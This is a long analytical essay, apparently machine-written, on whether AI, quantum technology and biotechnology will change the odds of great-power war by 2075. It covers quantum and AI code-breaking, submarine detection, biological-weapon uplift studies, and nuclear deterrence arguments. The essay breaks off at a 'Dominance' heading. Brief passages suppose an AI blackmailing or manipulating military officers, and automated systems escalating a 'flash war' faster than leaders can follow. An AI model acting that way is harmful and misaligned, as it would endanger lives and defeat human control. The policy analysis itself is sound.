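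The limit of one tenth of today's combat troops is a fair test for 2075, but an army could also shrink that much because its government felt safe or went bankrupt. The evidence would be more convincing if a great power at war captured a defended town from a capable enemy and governed its inhabitants for a year with at most a tenth of the people it would have needed in 2026, counting drone crews and police. It would also have to choose to use so few people when more recruits were available. In late 2026 Ukraine cannot find enough soldiers, and Russia keeps sending men into places where they may last half an hour.

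## Judging what quantum technology and biotechnology would add

Quantum technology and biotechnology have not been tested in war as drones have over almost five years in Ukraine, so most claims about them rest on laboratory results and calculations. Two of these claims, if true, could change the odds of a great war or a great disaster. One is that quantum sensors will expose the submarines that carry much of the nuclear force meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. The other is that biotechnology will let small groups kill on the scale of a great power. Code-breaking has received more attention than either, and in 2026 AI began to overtake quantum computers in that field.

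### How a quantum computer would break codes

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets. One publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. Similar mathematics lets a manufacturer sign a software update, so a drone or a power station can check where the update came from.

In RSA, one of the two main systems, the public key contains a huge number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. For RSA-2048, in which N has 2,048 binary digits, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack with ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need roughly 165 million years.

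The mathematician Peter Shor found a way round this in 1994 by turning the search for factors into a search for a repeating pattern. If N is 21, the pattern comes from dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on) by 21 and keeping the remainders. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then 2, 4, 8 again, so the pattern repeats every six steps.

- Because the sixth remainder is 1, 2^6 − 1 is a multiple of 21.
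- That number equals (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1), or 7 × 9.
- The factors of 21 must therefore be hiding in 7 and 9. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3.

Some starting numbers fail, so one tries another. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) follows the same steps for RSA-2048, from the length of the pattern to a factor of N and then to the private key.

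With a real key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1. It prepares a blend of an enormous number of exponents and computes all their remainders in one pass. It then makes the parts of the blend interfere so that answers that don't fit the pattern mostly cancel out. A measurement gives a clue to the pattern's length, which an ordinary computer uses to finish breaking the key.

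Elliptic-curve encryption, the other main system, relies on a different problem that Shor's method also solves. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that elliptic-curve keys are much shorter, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. But many military links use one secret key loaded at both ends beforehand, and quantum computers have no comparable shortcut for breaking this kind of encryption.

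### How large a machine

Qubits are error-prone, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of how many physical qubits it would take to break RSA-2048 encryption have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague put the number at 20 million, and in May 2025 Gidney cut it by a factor of 20, as *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) recounts.

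Babbush and his colleagues, most of them also at Google, then designed a quantum attack on the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. The attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million of the most demanding basic operations. They kept the design secret because they thought publishing it would help attackers, but released a mathematical proof that lets outsiders check the central claim without seeing the design.

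Two other groups think far fewer qubits would be enough. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that would use atoms held in place by lasers. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that would use a type of circuit that resists one of the two main kinds of error.

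| Estimate | Code | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and a colleague, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Existing kinds of chip, scaled up |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | About 1 million | About a week | The same |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | The same |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | About 10 days | Atom machines that check for errors 1,000 times a second |
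| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that avoid one kind of error for about 100 years |

The lower figures come from people with a stake in them. Several of Cain's group work for Oratomic and most of Pappalardo's for Alice & Bob, and both companies are developing these machines. Cain's smallest design, with about 10,000 qubits, would take perhaps a hundred times as long as the one in the table, or nearly three years, to break a single key. Pappalardo's group acknowledges that nobody has measured qubits nearly as stable as its design requires. With qubits stable for an hour, the design would need about 45,000 of them. Babbush's group thinks a large machine with simple wiring may be easier to build than a small one with complicated wiring.

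Existing machines are far behind all these designs. According to Cain and colleagues, the best processors in March 2026 had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Physicists had trapped 6,100 atoms in an array but had not computed with them. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports a calculation that autumn with 70 logical qubits, about 6% of 1,200.

A quantum computer must be reliable as well as large. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one failure in 200,000. If each of 90 million operations carried that risk, about 450 would fail, and a single uncorrected failure can spoil the result.

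On the most optimistic assumptions, the number of qubits needed for code-breaking has fallen about a thousandfold in seven years, and quantum computers are getting larger. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan found that most reports expected a code-breaking machine in 2040 or later. That now looks a little late, and it would be surprising if no state had one by 2075.

### The weaknesses AI found in 2026

AI may weaken secrecy before quantum computers do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies made the discoveries separately while testing the models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and kept the methods secret.

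They did not identify the weakened systems, but the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had already made a guess, based on an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-making and code-breaking agency, issued three days earlier. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. The NSA told organisations to look for those curves in their systems, while accepting RSA and a longer curve as temporary substitutes. It also credited AI companies with the discoveries and mentioned no leap in quantum hardware, so Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers.

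This is an inference that officials have not confirmed. But British officials did confirm an undisclosed discovery that affects cryptography in use, according to Tsai's (2026) round-up, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. If Valsorda is right, forecasters can no longer use qubit counts to predict when elliptic-curve encryption will fail.

The replacements are already available. NIST, the American standards institute, has approved two main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The joint statement says the new weaknesses do not affect either algorithm.

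However, Anthropic's models also found a quantum attack, released on 30 November, that would matter if engineers scaled up certain lattice systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found it hopelessly impractical against the actual standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few; for comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. But CIRG expects the attack to improve and wants NIST to approve more alternatives based on different mathematics. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic itself is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

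Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature system not yet in use, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data and messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was close to the best possible time for such discoveries, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and AI could expose the bad ones early. The exception he made was that AI might undermine all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. That would be much worse than a quantum computer, since there would be no replacement to switch to.

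### Replacing the old encryption

Governments have brought forward their deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto reports that a 2026 executive order moved the date for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that new American national security systems must use these algorithms from 1 January 2027. Google is aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the NSA's call to move quickly on the same day that three US government offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

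New encryption cannot protect messages that an enemy has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read it later. A patrol schedule from 2026 will be worthless in 2036, but a spy's name or the design of a warhead may not be. Old equipment is also a problem, because armies keep vehicles, satellites and missiles for decades. The NSA advisory tells organisations to identify which of their devices they can't update.

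Reading a rival's messages could make war more or less likely. It could correct some of the misjudgements that lead to war in Fearon's model. But in 1941 American code-breakers read Japan's diplomatic cables and could see the negotiations failing, and Japan still attacked Pearl Harbor.

Forged signatures are more dangerous than stolen messages, because an attacker might use them to send a false update to thousands of drones or disrupt the networks that commanders use. A state would be most tempted to attack when it has replaced its encryption and its rival hasn't, because the advantage would soon expire. But the great powers are replacing their encryption early, and the networks that control nuclear weapons depend less on public-key cryptography than the internet does. The most likely result is more spying and sabotage, with a small extra risk of great-power war for a decade or so.

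### Finding submarines

Quantum sensors measure magnetism, gravity or motion through their effects on atoms. Navigation is the most advanced military use. British researchers and companies tested quantum navigation equipment on an aircraft in 2024, and other groups have since tested sensors that determine position from small variations in the Earth's magnetic field. A submarine with such equipment would need to come near the surface less often to check its position, so quantum navigation would make retaliation more secure.

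One worry is that better sensors will find the submarines that carry most of America's deployed long-range nuclear warheads and all of Britain's. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. Their forecast relied on progress in many kinds of sensor, of which quantum magnetometers were only one.

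A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have searched for that disturbance since the Second World War. Its strength falls roughly with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be about 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it 10 times as far away. Airborne detectors today have a range of very roughly 1 km, so reaching 10 km would take a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity, and reaching 100 km would take a millionfold improvement.

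Even that assumes a quiet background. Salt water moving through the Earth's magnetic field creates fields of its own, as do solar storms, rocks on the seabed and the aircraft carrying the sensor. A more sensitive detector also picks up more of this noise. Combining several sensors can remove some of it, but beyond a few kilometres noise is often a bigger obstacle than limited sensitivity.

The size of the ocean also matters. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 5 million square kilometres, and an aircraft flies at 400 km/h.

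| Detection range on each side | Aircraft | Time to search the area once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 260 days |
| 10 km | 1 | 26 days |
| 1 km | 10 | 26 days |
| 10 km | 100 | About 6 hours |

Using ten times as many aircraft helps as much as making the sensor a thousand times better. The strongest case that the oceans will become transparent therefore depends less on quantum sensors than on large numbers of cheap drones, with AI to sort real signals from false alarms. The last row leaves out refuelling, bad weather and an enemy who shoots at the drones. AI can also help the side that is hiding, as the RAND researchers argue about land war.

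Submarines give gravity sensors an even weaker signal. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so its overall pull on a distant sensor is almost the same as that water's would be. The small difference comes from the uneven distribution of weight inside the hull, and it fades quickly with distance. Quantum radar would not help either, because seawater absorbs radio waves within a few metres. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2019 that quantum radar would not improve the US military's capabilities, though it was more hopeful about quantum sensors for navigation.

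Chinese researchers have reported several advances in magnetic detection, including 2025 sea trials of an atomic magnetometer hung from a drone. No public test has shown a quantum sensor tracking a quiet submarine across open ocean. A navy that could do this would keep it secret, so the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence than usual that no such sensor exists. But even a secret magnetic sensor would have to detect a signal that weakens with the cube of distance.

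History also gives reason to doubt that exposure quickly leads to war. Owen Cote, a historian of submarine warfare at MIT, describes how the American navy could follow many Soviet missile submarines during parts of the Cold War, using its own submarines and microphones on the seabed. The Soviet Union built quieter submarines, and longer-range missiles that let the submarines stay close to home. The United States did not attack, and it would still have faced the Soviet missiles on land.

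An attacker also has to find every submarine at nearly the same time. If ten are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the chance of locating all ten is only 35%. One that escapes can destroy dozens of cities. Fearon has argued that the great powers will remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons despite such advances. The danger is greater for Britain, which normally keeps only one armed submarine on patrol. It is also greater for any government that believes the claims about transparent oceans and panics.

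### Changing soldiers' bodies

Armies have long given soldiers drugs. The German armed forces ordered some 35 million stimulant tablets for the campaigns of spring and summer 1940, then restricted them because of addiction and exhaustion. British and American crews took amphetamines, and several air forces have since tested or approved milder drugs that keep tired pilots awake. These drugs postpone the effects of missing sleep but don't make a rested person a better soldier.

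Official studies look much further ahead. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019), a study for the US Department of Defense, considered four changes to soldiers feasible by 2050: enhanced eyesight, enhanced hearing, muscle control through a web of sensors, and direct links between brains and machines. British and German defence planners argued in *Human Augmentation* (2021) that those who best combine people and machines will win future wars, rather than those with the most advanced technology.

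The experiments are more modest. US Special Operations Command spent six years trying to build a powered armoured suit and gave up on the complete suit in 2019. Brain implants have worked better. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced that a paralysed volunteer with an implant had controlled several simulated aircraft at once. But a healthy soldier would need brain surgery to get an implant, and a joystick and good software already provide most of the same control.

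Gene editing before birth would take longest to produce soldiers. If parents agreed to it for a child born in 2035, that child would turn eighteen in 2053, and the army would have had to guess in the 2030s what kind of soldier it would want. Drugs and gene therapy for adults would avoid that delay. A government that ignored the legal and ethical objections might get ahead of others.

None of this would save an infantryman whose life expectancy under massed drones is half an hour. Enhancement could matter more for the people who supervise machines, if it let one operator handle twenty drones instead of two, but software is improving much faster than brains are. Enhancement slightly delays the point when soldiers become obsolete and hardly affects whether great powers fight.

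### Biological weapons as a deterrent

People sometimes call biological weapons the poor man's atomic bomb. A weak state that couldn't afford nuclear weapons might try to deter stronger states by threatening them with disease. If that worked, it would support peace, though mostly for small states.

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz gave good reasons to doubt that biological weapons deter attack in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003). A deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, but a state that breaks the Biological Weapons Convention has to hide its programme. The weapons' effects are also hard to predict, and the enemy can prepare with vaccines and masks. Iraq had biological weapons by the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition suspected this, vaccinated many of its troops and attacked anyway.

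A disease that spreads from person to person may also reach the country that released it, which makes it a poor weapon for a limited war over territory. It could still tempt a regime that expects to be destroyed anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to catch violations, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons. Cantafio Apitz and Marijan expect research on biological weapons, despite the ban, to advance faster than human enhancement.

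### Biological weapons in the hands of small groups

So far small groups have killed few people with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed because it lacked practical skill, and it turned to a chemical weapon. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced scientist in the government's biodefence programme. AI might give small groups the practical skill that Aum lacked.

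*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had only the internet. Both groups had little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

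So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out little beyond a dramatic effect from those models.

Tasks on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices using it often came close to experts or beat them. The exception was long written answers about viruses, where AI made no clear difference. Both results can be true, because a beginner can still make mistakes in the lab after a chatbot has explained the procedure.

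The models in Hong's trial are now about a year and a half old, and developers describe their newer ones more cautiously. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for help with new types of these weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and crossing a threshold is a reason for stronger safeguards but does not prove that a novice could succeed.

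The lack of manual skill may matter less over fifty years, because automated laboratories could do the work that beginners get wrong. Defences will improve too. Scientists went from the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus to an authorised vaccine in under a year, and AI may shorten that time. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and even a vaccine that arrives after a few months could be too late for millions of people.

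A deliberate epidemic that killed 100 million people would not affect any of the four statements for 2075 unless armies also fought. It could start a great-power war if one government blamed another. This is a real danger because investigators may take months to find the source and may never convince everyone. Forecasters should give the risk of such an epidemic its own probability rather than include it in the odds of war.

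### Claims, evidence and outcomes

| Technology | Claimed effect | Present evidence | Outcome favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-breaking by quantum computers | Rivals can read secrets and forge orders | The method is sound, but machines are far too small and replacement has begun | More spying; slightly higher odds of great-power war during the changeover |
| Code-breaking by AI | The same, but sooner | Two companies found real weaknesses; which systems they affect is not public | The same |
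| Quantum sensors against submarines | Nuclear retaliation becomes unreliable | No public demonstration at long range; range grows only with the cube root of sensitivity | Great-power war if the claim came true, which is unlikely |
| Quantum navigation | Submarines and missiles need satellites less | Successful field tests | Peace between great powers, slightly |
| Enhanced soldiers | People keep up with machines | Stimulants and laboratory experiments | None clearly; may delay the obsolescence of soldiers |
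| Biological weapons as a deterrent | Weak states become safe from attack | Iraq's did not prevent an attack in 1991 | Little effect |
| Biological weapons used by small groups | Mass killing without an army | Few deaths so far; AI helps on screen, with no clear benefit yet in the laboratory | None directly; great-power war if one state wrongly blames another |

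## Testing the case for peace between great powers

No sensor or biological weapon has yet given a great power a way to escape nuclear retaliation. This supports the best-known argument for peace between great powers, which depends on the threat of retaliation. Some people also expect peace because they think AI will help governments judge each other correctly and keep their promises. Others think it will make everyone so rich that conquest is not worthwhile, or make one state too strong for anyone to resist.

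### Mutual vulnerability

James Fearon, who devised the bargaining model, has also made the best case that nuclear deterrence will survive AI. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He intends the argument to apply to today's models, AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

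A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so size protects a country much less than it used to. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, yet neither country could safely invade it. By the same logic, a country whose economy grew enormously thanks to AI still could not conquer a nuclear rival unless it could first destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons or build a nearly perfect defense against them.

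For such a strike to work, the attacker has to find every target at once, and the defender can make that very hard. If a general chooses between plans by flipping a coin in a closed room, even a superintelligence cannot predict the result, because it lacks the necessary information. Decoys, which can be cheap, make the search even harder.

Nobody can rehearse the attack either. An air traffic system improves because people run it every day, but a disarming strike happens once, and Fearon doubts that AI could even estimate its chance of success. A plan with 1,000 steps that all have to work would succeed 37% of the time if each step were 99.9% reliable, and 90% of the time if each were 99.99% reliable. A real plan would have backups, but the attacker still could not find out which reliability figure was right without starting a nuclear war.

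The difference matters because an attacker has to be very sure. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how sure. Let π be the chance that the strike works, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. Striking is better than waiting only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero. For a prize worth 100 and an attack that costs 10, the results are:

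| Damage if the strike fails | Chance of success the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 200 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 99.1% |

An attacker might instead try to hack the systems that control the weapons. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper. Crews could load a missile's targets before launch so that it needed no later signals. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's officers and leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. Blackmail is a less exotic threat than he suggests, since spies have always used it. But an attacker would have to corrupt people across several separate forces without anyone reporting it.

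A missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships and submarines cannot follow.

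Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion from the history of war. When opponents act unpredictably, even a perfect intelligence will sometimes lose. Germany's plan to defeat France in 1940 could have ended with its own army surrounded. He thinks AI might identify the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

The argument is weakest on timing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late this century. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the earlier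 pace, and the last of the twelve planned submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

The tenfold figure is an illustration, not a forecast, and faster research would not change how quickly a submarine's magnetic signal fades with distance. Not all of Fearon's countermeasures take eleven years, since a state could deploy decoys or hide bombs abroad much sooner. Some of the quickest responses are also the most frightening. Two countries that had hidden nuclear weapons in each other's cities would still deter each other, but an accident or a discovery could kill millions. Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive.

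A bigger problem for the forecast of peace is that its argument is mainly about conquest. Fearon compares war before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. This makes conquest very unlikely, but he says it does not rule out major fighting over places such as Taiwan or Kashmir. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought over the heights near Kargil in Kashmir in 1999 and lost roughly 1,000 soldiers between them. A war of that size between great powers would prove the forecast for 2075 false. Small wars elsewhere could continue either way.

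Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about states. If AI let anyone design a deadly, infectious germ, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Threats of retaliation do little to deter someone who has no cities to lose. He also expects AI to help people spread distrust, which would leave governments less able to deal with such an attack. The great powers have a common interest in preventing these attacks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But the same biology is used to make medicines, and inspectors would find it very hard to tell the two uses apart.

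### Better information

Deterrence keeps the peace by making war costly, while better information would do so by reducing disagreement about who would win. In the earlier example of a low-cost war, with costs of 3 and 2, a disagreement of 10 percentage points left no possible deal. If AI forecasts cut the disagreement to 3 points, the two states could settle, because the first would accept anything above 60 and its rival would concede up to 62. But if robots then cut the costs to 1 each, a disagreement of 3 points would again rule out a deal. AI would therefore have to keep the disagreement smaller than the two states' combined costs, even as it lowers those costs.

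Some evidence suggests that information helps keep the peace. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay from a Stanford research project, cites a finding by Early and Gartzke that countries with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with many casualties. This evidence is weak, since countries with satellites also tend to be rich, and several have nuclear weapons.

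The same essay explains why the effect might not last. A rival that can predict a government's every move will offer it less, so the government has a reason to create new uncertainty, for instance by arming unpredictably. Governments might also distrust the forecasts. Each could run its own national system and believe whichever answer suited it, much as people argued over rival models during the pandemic.

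Information can also encourage an attack. Pruet and colleagues warn that a clearer picture may convince a government that it can win. If AI finds a flaw in a rival's air defences, the government that knows about it can't prove its advantage without giving the rival a chance to fix the flaw. The two sides therefore continue to disagree about the odds, and the better-informed one has a reason to attack soon.

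Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far a rival has got. Her chapter in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a long, uncertain approach to AGI would prolong the danger, so moving quickly could be safer, provided that rivals can see each other's progress.

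Kreps expects AGI to help leaders foresee the consequences of their decisions. It could simulate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade inside the target country, or the chance that a proxy war would grow. Governments and companies would each build their own simulators but agree on common ways to test them. She also sees an advantage in the sameness that critics complain about in AI writing and art, because rivals whose systems gave similar answers would be less likely to misread each other.

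Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because companies in a race skip precautions. He reports that outside testers were getting days or weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

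He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than leaders can understand what is happening. It would be a military version of the stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out and then restore huge sums within minutes. Brundage adds that deterrence became fairly stable during the Cold War only after years of diplomacy and new ideas, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months. This answers Kreps's example well, because it suggests that the superpowers needed time as well as information.

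Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in mathematics and programming since then has been closer to his forecast. If AGI arrives that soon, the murky period she described will be short whatever governments do, and they will have less to gain from racing through it.

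Kreps's case for peace depends on openness, but a race gives the leader reasons to hide its progress. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, so a rival that followed only published test results would have missed them. She admits that a state could be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not.

One experiment, reported in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, has tested part of this dispute. Researchers ran crisis games in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional Green State whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was threatening Green's ally. The researchers told one group how advanced Purple's military AI was but did not tell the other. There was no statistically significant difference between the strategies the two groups chose. Most players in both groups combined diplomacy,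 economic pressure and military moves.

The experiment had about 15 people in each group, so it could have detected only a large effect, and it concerned the military AI of 2023, not AGI. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities still wanted to find out and made more diplomatic approaches. Kreps is probably right that governments will want clarity, but the games provide no evidence that governments will behave recklessly without it.

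### Promises that a government cannot break

Even perfect information does not solve a commitment problem. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The state that is falling behind in AI has a 60% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance in ten years.

- If it fights now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50.
- If it waits, its rival will later concede no more than 20 + 10 = 30.
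- The rival expects 40 − 10 = 30 from a war today, so it would gladly promise a permanent share of 55 and keep 45.

Suppose two great powers could make a deal that both prefer to war, but both know that in ten years one of them will be strong enough to take back most of what it promised. They could avoid a war if something made the promise unbreakable.

AI might help keep the peace by making treaties easier to monitor. Governments could then sign short agreements on single issues and renegotiate them often, instead of relying on broad alliances and mutual trust. A treaty about AI itself is harder to monitor. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable,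 for instance by running it on distinctive hardware.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building treaty inspection into advanced AI chips. Each chip would carry a small extra processor, sealed in a case that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This processor could report what the chip had been doing without revealing secrets. In a stricter version, it would also enforce rules, such as a ban on training very large models that had not passed safety tests. It would accept new rules only if all or most of the treaty's members had signed them electronically, so no government could switch off the old ones on its own.

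The designers would have to satisfy countries that expect each other to cheat. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side build its own processor and that the chip run only when the two agree. Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If they checked one in every 1,000 and a cheat had slipped in 1,000 doctored chips, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of the doctored chips. That is useful but would not reassure a government that thought its survival was at stake, so the proposal adds several other checks.

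A treaty also has to promise something worthwhile. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, perhaps by limiting computing power or making the leader share its best models. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance as long as it did not threaten other countries' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer a sovereignty guarantee and laggards to prefer a balance of power. A laggard that accepted a sovereignty guarantee might later face a weapon that the negotiators had not foreseen, and by then be too weak to renegotiate.

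A chip cannot check everything. It could have trouble telling whether the drone it controls is dropping parcels or bombs, and limits on computing power do not stop researchers from writing more efficient programs. A state that secretly found a flaw in the chips could escape the rules while everyone else still obeyed them. The paper calls these guarantees radical and speculative. A treaty that only slowed a sudden breakout would still be valuable because it would give the other members time to react.

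Rivals can also use binding commitments to make threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Michael Horowitz and colleagues suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans have less control. If two rivals each programmed their forces never to accept less than 60 of a prize worth 100, both commitments would be perfectly credible and no settlement would be possible. Binding promises favour peace only if rivals agree on the terms before they bind themselves.

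### Abundance

AI might also leave states with less to fight over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the possibility that scarcity would largely stop causing conflict, an idea it credits to Eric Drexler and to William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Drexler calls the idea "Paretotopian", after the economists' term for a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

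Suppose two states have 50 units of wealth each and AI multiplies the world's wealth a hundredfold. If they share it peacefully, each ends up with 5,000. A state that fought for everything and won would have 10,000. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to well-being, peace brings 6.6 doublings and victory only one more. If losing would leave a state with its original 50, it should therefore fight only if it is at least 87% sure of winning.

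The bargaining model, which compares the damage a war would do with the value of what is being fought over, supports the same conclusion. If a war would do 25 units of damage, that is a quarter of the value of a province worth 100, but two and a half times the province's value if it has fallen to 10 for both sides.

The calculation is different for a government that wants to be ahead of its rival. If each holds half the world's wealth, victory would double the winner's share whether the total is 100 or 10,000. Growth cannot put both rivals ahead, and it cannot create more of a disputed place such as Jerusalem or Taiwan. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is about national unity and military position as well as wealth, so a richer China might want the island just as much and find a war easier to afford. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal goes further and argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

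Growth may also be uneven. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence could plausibly raise growth to tens of per cent a year in the countries that have it. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows by 30% a year for a decade while the other grows by 3%, the slower one's economy ends up 34% larger but only about a tenth the size of its rival's. Its generals would have good reason to worry about that gap, even if its citizens were happier than ever.

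History offers little independent evidence that abundance brings peace. Average incomes in western Europe nearly tripled between 1820 and 1913, and then its richest countries went to war. After 1945 western Europe became much richer and stayed peaceful, but it also had American protection, nuclear weapons and new shared institutions. Wealth probably helps once states feel safe from each other, but it does not make them safe.

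### Dominance

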